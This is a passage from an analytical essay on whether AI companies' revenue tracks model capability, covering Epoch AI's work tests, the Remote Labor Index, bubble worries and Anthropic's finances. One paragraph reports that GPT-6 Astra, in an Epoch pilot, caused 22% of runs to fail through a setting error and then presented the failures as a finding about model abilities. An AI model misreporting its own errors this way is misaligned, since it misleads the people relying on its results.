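One way to separate the explanations is to take the organisation out of the test, by giving a model real work and the tools it needs, then seeing whether an expert would accept the result. Epoch AI did this with its own staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, researchers gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI graded the output by hand against the standards it applies to its own employees. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could safely hand that task over to the model.

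*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was evaluating could produce, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much information into a chart that readers would have struggled to follow it.

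*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard either, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the ECI.

These results support Patel's view. Epoch's staff know the models well and were keen to see what they could do, so bureaucracy can't explain the failures. When a model did become good enough, Epoch moved quickly. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test and now partly automates that step in its daily work. However, an AI research group is likely to adopt AI faster than an insurer or a hospital.

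Removing that task also biases the test, because if Epoch takes out whatever the models can already do, only tasks they fail will remain. And 11 tasks from a single research organisation are a narrow sample of the economy.

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Fable 5, did work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, about six times the best score of 2.5% when the index was released. Some of the increase may come from the Center's improvements to the software through which the newer models work. By this measure, models still fail at most freelance jobs.

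Hong and colleagues suggest that such failures help to explain why AI's economic impact lags behind its benchmark scores. Every task that a model completed to 65% would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it. If a person takes five hours to write a report, and checking and repairing an AI draft takes four, the model saves one hour. A much better model might still save only two or three, but once its drafts need no checking, it saves all five. Returns can therefore stay low through years of real progress and then rise suddenly, which makes them a poor measure of how fast capability is improving. They better indicate how many whole jobs a model can take over, and that number is still small in both the surveys and the work tests.

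### The bubble debate

In 2025 many people took weak returns as a sign that AI was a financial bubble. In mid-August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Fortune's article about the NANDA report appeared a few days later, on 18 August. The next day shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by about 3.5% and shares in the software company Palantir by more than 9%. Market reports blamed both Altman's remark and the NANDA report's 95% figure. Investors were also nervous about an upcoming speech by the head of the US central bank, so nobody can say how much of the fall the report caused.

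The warnings continued that autumn. In October, the Bank of England said that AI companies' share prices looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp correction had grown. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos called AI an industrial bubble in which investors fund good and bad ideas alike, but he expected society to benefit enormously from the inventions that survive. Google head Sundar Pichai saw elements of irrationality in the boom. Both men run or own large stakes in companies that invest heavily in AI, and neither doubted that the technology worked.

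Deals in which suppliers financed their own customers added to the worry. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI built data centres with Nvidia's chips. In October AMD, a rival chip maker, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if it bought enough AMD chips and met other targets. Telecoms equipment makers had similarly lent money to their customers in the late 1990s, and lost heavily when those customers failed.

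Such deals can make demand for chips look stronger than it is, because some of the money Nvidia receives was originally its own. They inflate OpenAI's revenue much less, because a person who pays for ChatGPT, or a bank that buys access to a model for its programmers, isn't spending Nvidia's investment. Circular financing therefore makes chip makers' sales less trustworthy as a signal than sales of AI models.

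Shares can also be overpriced even when the technology works as well as its supporters hoped. A share price depends on the profit investors expect the company to keep, and competition can give most of the benefit to customers. Suppose investors value an AI company at $500 billion because they expect it to earn $25 billion a year. Its models turn out as capable as expected, but rivals with equally good models force it to cut prices, and it earns only $10 billion. At the same multiple of profit, the company is worth $200 billion, 60% less. Internet shares collapsed after March 2000, but internet use kept growing every year.

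Since then, the claim that few customers really want AI has become harder to defend. At the current pace, customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic together more in a year than Nvidia proposed to invest in OpenAI in total. It is still unclear whether investors have paid too much, and OpenAI's run rate has been flat since September, which gives them some reason to worry.

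## What else moves revenue besides capability

Customers plainly want AI, but they could pay more for it each year even if the models had improved very little. To see how, one can split an AI company's revenue into three factors:

revenue = total compute × share used to serve customers × revenue per unit of compute

An AI company uses some of its chips to answer customers' requests and the rest to train new models and run experiments. If a company has 100,000 chips, serves customers with 40% of them and earns $50,000 a year from each of those, its revenue is $2 billion a year. It can double that by buying another 100,000 chips and splitting them the same way, or by moving another 40% of its existing chips from research to customers. Better models mostly raise the revenue from each chip that serves customers, because customers pay more for what it produces.

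### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo used this breakdown to question Larsen's premise that Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. Anthropic's compute would only about triple each year, so the other two factors together would have to grow about 3.3 times for revenue to grow tenfold. Kokotajlo thought Anthropic had managed this in the past largely by giving customers a bigger share of its chips. That share can't exceed 100%, so this can't go on for long, and afterwards the company would have to charge far more for each unit of compute.

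Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If compute triples in a year, it grows by only about a third in a quarter, so the other two factors must have grown about 2.5-fold in three months. Kokotajlo admitted he was surprised but stood by the argument. Its arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't limit how fast the other two factors can change. The growth also surprised Anthropic. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a 30 billion revenue run rate*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew at a pace of 80-fold a year, and he blamed its difficulties with compute on the difference.

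Figures from Anthropic's prospectus allow a rough estimate of all three factors, in dollars rather than chips. Kahn reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.35-fold, to $2.4 billion. Totals in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing, imply that compute and infrastructure spending was about $8.9 billion in the same half-year. That spending totaled $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If it rose from quarter to quarter that year, the first half accounted for at most $2.9 billion.

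| Factor | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | at most $2.9 billion | $8.9 billion | at least 3.1-fold |
| Share used to serve customers | at least 35% | 27% | fell |
| Revenue per dollar of serving cost | $1.14 | $6.80 | 6-fold |
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion | 14-fold |

Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue growth beyond what its extra compute explains came from earning more on each dollar it spent serving customers, rather than from taking chips away from research. This estimate would be off if Anthropic books some serving costs, such as those for free Claude users, under another heading.

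Better models can explain a good part of that sixfold rise. Anthropic charges five times as much per token (the unit of text that models read and write) for Fable 5.1 as for the smaller Sonnet 5.5, and customers wouldn't pay that if the cheaper model did the job equally well. But the company may also have found ways to serve the same model with fewer chips, or kept its chips in use more of the time. It had also been selling at a loss. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (2026), a blog post by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, cites a report that Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue in 2024. Some of the later improvement may come from the end of that subsidy.

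Anthropic can't easily repeat the rise in revenue per dollar of serving cost. Serving costs were about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and another 3.3-fold rise would bring them down to between 4 and 5%. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reaches a similar figure and describes it as hard to believe, because a company's margin depends on how much better its model is than the next best one. The essay argues that compute is more likely to become expensive. If a model as good as a human software engineer could run on one Nvidia H100 chip, renting that chip should cost over $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times the going rate. Revenue per chip would then rise with capability even if AI companies' margins didn't. A chip shortage could also raise revenue per chip without any improvement in the models.

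### Progress or diffusion

A customer who spends more may be paying for a better model or using the same model more widely. You and Bye ask how much revenue growth comes from capability progress and how much from diffusion, because diffusion slows after a few years while progress can keep opening new markets. They think both have mattered a great deal.

Coding agents show how hard it is to separate capability progress from diffusion. After the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's run rate rose by a little over half in the first six weeks of 2026, then more than doubled in the next eight. The delay suggests that revenue grew through diffusion, as programmers tried the agents and their employers bought more access, rather than responding to capability at once. But the agents had to be good enough to spread. Because the effects of progress and diffusion multiply, it makes little sense to say that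 one caused 60% of the growth and the other 40%.

Anthropic's existing customers seem to account for most of its growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue had grown 12-fold. A law firm's bill might grow ninefold through diffusion, because nine times as many of its lawyers use Claude. Better capability might raise a software company's bill as much with the same number of programmers, because a newer agent can work for hours, reading files and running tests, where an older one would have got stuck after a few minutes.

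Watching revenue while the model stayed the same would help separate the effect of capability from the effects of other factors. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 by August 2026, so its recent record has no long period without a new model.

### Similar models, very different revenue

Companies with similar models earn different amounts, which suggests that capability is not the main influence on revenue. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with those that companies sell only as a service, by finding when a service-only model first reached each downloadable model's score on an index of several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

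Moonshot's revenue is much further behind than that. You and Bye put every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic below $1 billion a year, as of late 2025 or 2026. Some of those figures predate the best Chinese models, but that can't explain such a large difference. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows the best open model five points behind the leader on the ECI in September. By Lifland and colleagues' formula, which ties a tenfold rise in revenue to 15 ECI points, a five-point lead should be worth about 2.2 times as much revenue. Anthropic was earning at least 65 times as much as any of these smaller developers. The formula was fitted to the leading company over time, and it evidently doesn't apply to companies slightly behind.

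This is partly because developers of downloadable models don't collect most of the money their models bring in. Other companies can run the models and charge for them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts such models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI handled for developers at the end of March. The maker of Cursor, a coding tool, built its own model on one of Moonshot's. Downloadable models also have lower prices. Mozilla found one that scored two points below Fable 5 on another index at 30% of the price.

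A small lead can also be worth a lot to customers. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67% of jobs, and one that gets 95% right finishes only 36%. Alternatively, benchmarks may overstate how capable the trailing models are. DeepSeek's R1 model was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure at its release in January 2025, yet Cloutier and colleagues write that no one used it for economically valuable work. In that case, low revenue was a better guide to the model's capability than benchmarks were. They think the newer Chinese models are different, and can do many of the coding tasks that have earned Anthropic so much money. If they are right, the gap in revenue should now shrink, or prices should fall.

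OpenAI and Anthropic make a cleaner comparison, because both sell their best models directly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists their best public models as tied at about 174 on the ECI in late November. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion was about 60% higher than OpenAI's $50 billion, and differences in how they book cloud sales explain only a small part of the gap.

Pricing probably explains more. Albergotti (2026), in *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, found that a $20 subscription to OpenAI's coding agent lasted longer than one to Anthropic's and cost less to top up. Albergotti suggests that OpenAI was giving up revenue to win users it could charge later. The two companies also have different customers. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, many for free, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. A company's revenue therefore depends heavily on whom it sells to and how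 aggressively it charges them.

### Revenue slowed while research sped up

Following one company over time avoids many of these problems, since its customers and accounting change less. Anthropic's growth in 2026 slowed sharply.

| Period | Measure | Growth | Pace over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Run rate | more than tripled | about 80-fold |
| Second quarter | Recognised revenue | 144% | 36-fold |
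| Third quarter | Recognised revenue | 47% | 4.6-fold |
| End of July to end of October | Run rate | 25% | 2.4-fold |

Much of the growth in recognised revenue recorded for the second quarter happened in March, so the run rate shows more accurately than recognised revenue when the slowdown happened. The run rate rose from $65 billion to about $71 billion over August and September, then by another $10 billion in October.

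Capability progress seems to have sped up over the same year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on extensive access to the company, estimates that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has also been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

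If revenue followed the ECI, doubling the speed of the ECI would square revenue's yearly growth factor, so Anthropic's ninefold growth in 2025 would become about 80-fold. Anthropic grew at that pace for only one quarter. Over the first ten months of 2026, its run rate grew ninefold, a pace of about 14-fold a year, which is faster than in 2025 but far short of 80-fold.

A shortage of compute may have held sales back. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its total compute spending, on compute under short-term contracts. It says this costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals, which suggests that it was short of chips. However, total compute spending rose by nearly 80% while revenue rose by 47%, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Some of the extra spending went on higher prices, and some may have gone on research.

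Anthropic also cut prices. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Revenue would have grown by 52% without them, so they explain little of the slowdown directly. But a company that can't serve its existing customers would not usually cut prices, so the cuts suggest that competition mattered as well as supply.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames the models. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, some worried about how Anthropic retained their data when they used Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Others told Mowshowitz's readers to expect less use in the summer anyway. OpenAI's run rate reportedly grew 70% in the same quarter, which is consistent with customers moving between the two companies. Anthropic's models could have improved quickly and still lost ground, because customers compare each model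 with the alternatives.

OpenAI's revenue has also been out of step with a measure of its models' capability. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measure of how well its models predict the next piece of text before OpenAI trains them in specific skills. By Parekh's reading of the chart, the models barely improved from late 2023 to 2025 and then improved steeply in 2026. Revenue followed nearly the opposite pattern, rising from an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023 to about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and then growing only 2.5-fold in the next eleven months. Pachocki warns that the measure misses gains from reasoning, and OpenAI introduced its reasoning models during the flat period, so revenue may have reflected progress that the measure missed.

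### Falling prices

Revenue can also understate progress, because AI companies keep cutting the price of the same capability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected prices for running benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching a given score falls five- to tenfold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the decline at about 13-fold a year.

If the price of a task falls tenfold and customers buy eight times as many tasks, revenue falls by a fifth even though AI does eight times the work. Tunguz gives the real example of GLM-5.3-Flash, a small Chinese model that scores the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on one widely used index and costs 90 to 97% less. A company that moved $1 million of work from Opus to GLM would add between $30,000 and $100,000 to the industry's revenue instead of $1 million, and it would get the same work done if the scores are a fair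 guide.

Falling prices haven't reduced revenue much so far, because many customers spend the savings on better models. Anthropic's $600 million of price cuts came to less than 4% of its third-quarter revenue. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on benchmarks has come from using more expensive models. The tenfold fall in price applies to a fixed level of capability, and the best available model can cost as much as ever. Revenue would fail to reflect a lot of progress if customers decided that last year's capability was enough.

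### Models that are not on sale

Models that a company keeps to itself earn nothing from customers, however capable they are. Parekh reports that OpenAI has an unreleased model which predicts text better than anything it sells. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1 only to approved customers in fields such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but different safeguards. Unreleased and restricted models can speed up a company's research long before they affect its sales, which is another reason METR's estimate and Anthropic's revenue could diverge.

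The gap may now widen, because Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the pause as part of a wider effort to slow the field down. The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

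If the pause lasts, customers will use the same Anthropic models for months, which would be close to the missing experiment on diffusion. Rapid growth then would be good evidence that revenue can rise a long way without new capability. Slow growth would be harder to interpret, because diffusion might have ended or customers might have left for OpenAI, which is still free to release new models. The most useful figure would be how much Anthropic's remaining customers spend, adjusted for any change in price.

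### Spending that overstates value

About four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, which customers pay even when an agent fails. Some of that revenue therefore reflects neither better models nor useful work. If an agent needs three tries at a task and each costs $2, the customer pays $6. A better model that succeeds on the first try for $3 would halve the company's revenue from that task.

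Revenue also depends on a few large customers. According to Sacra, five of them provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. Their share fell to 21% in the third quarter, so growth had become broader. But a large buyer can leave for reasons unrelated to the models. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in another 5–7% of revenue. They presumably found the models useful, but Anthropic may cut them off.

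Few contracts would stop customers from leaving. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about ten weeks' worth at its run rate. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Those deals would make revenue steadier but slower to reflect changes in capability, since committed customers can't respond to a disappointing model by leaving.

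Wasteful spending by customers is harder to measure. If the story about a client that spent $500 million in a month is true, uncapped use by employees can add billions to a run rate. But it would take about twelve such clients overspending at once to account for the rise in Anthropic's run rate between the end of 2025 and October 2026. No client could have spent that much every month for nine months, because no customer provided more than 10% of revenue in that time, and 10% was about $3.3 billion.
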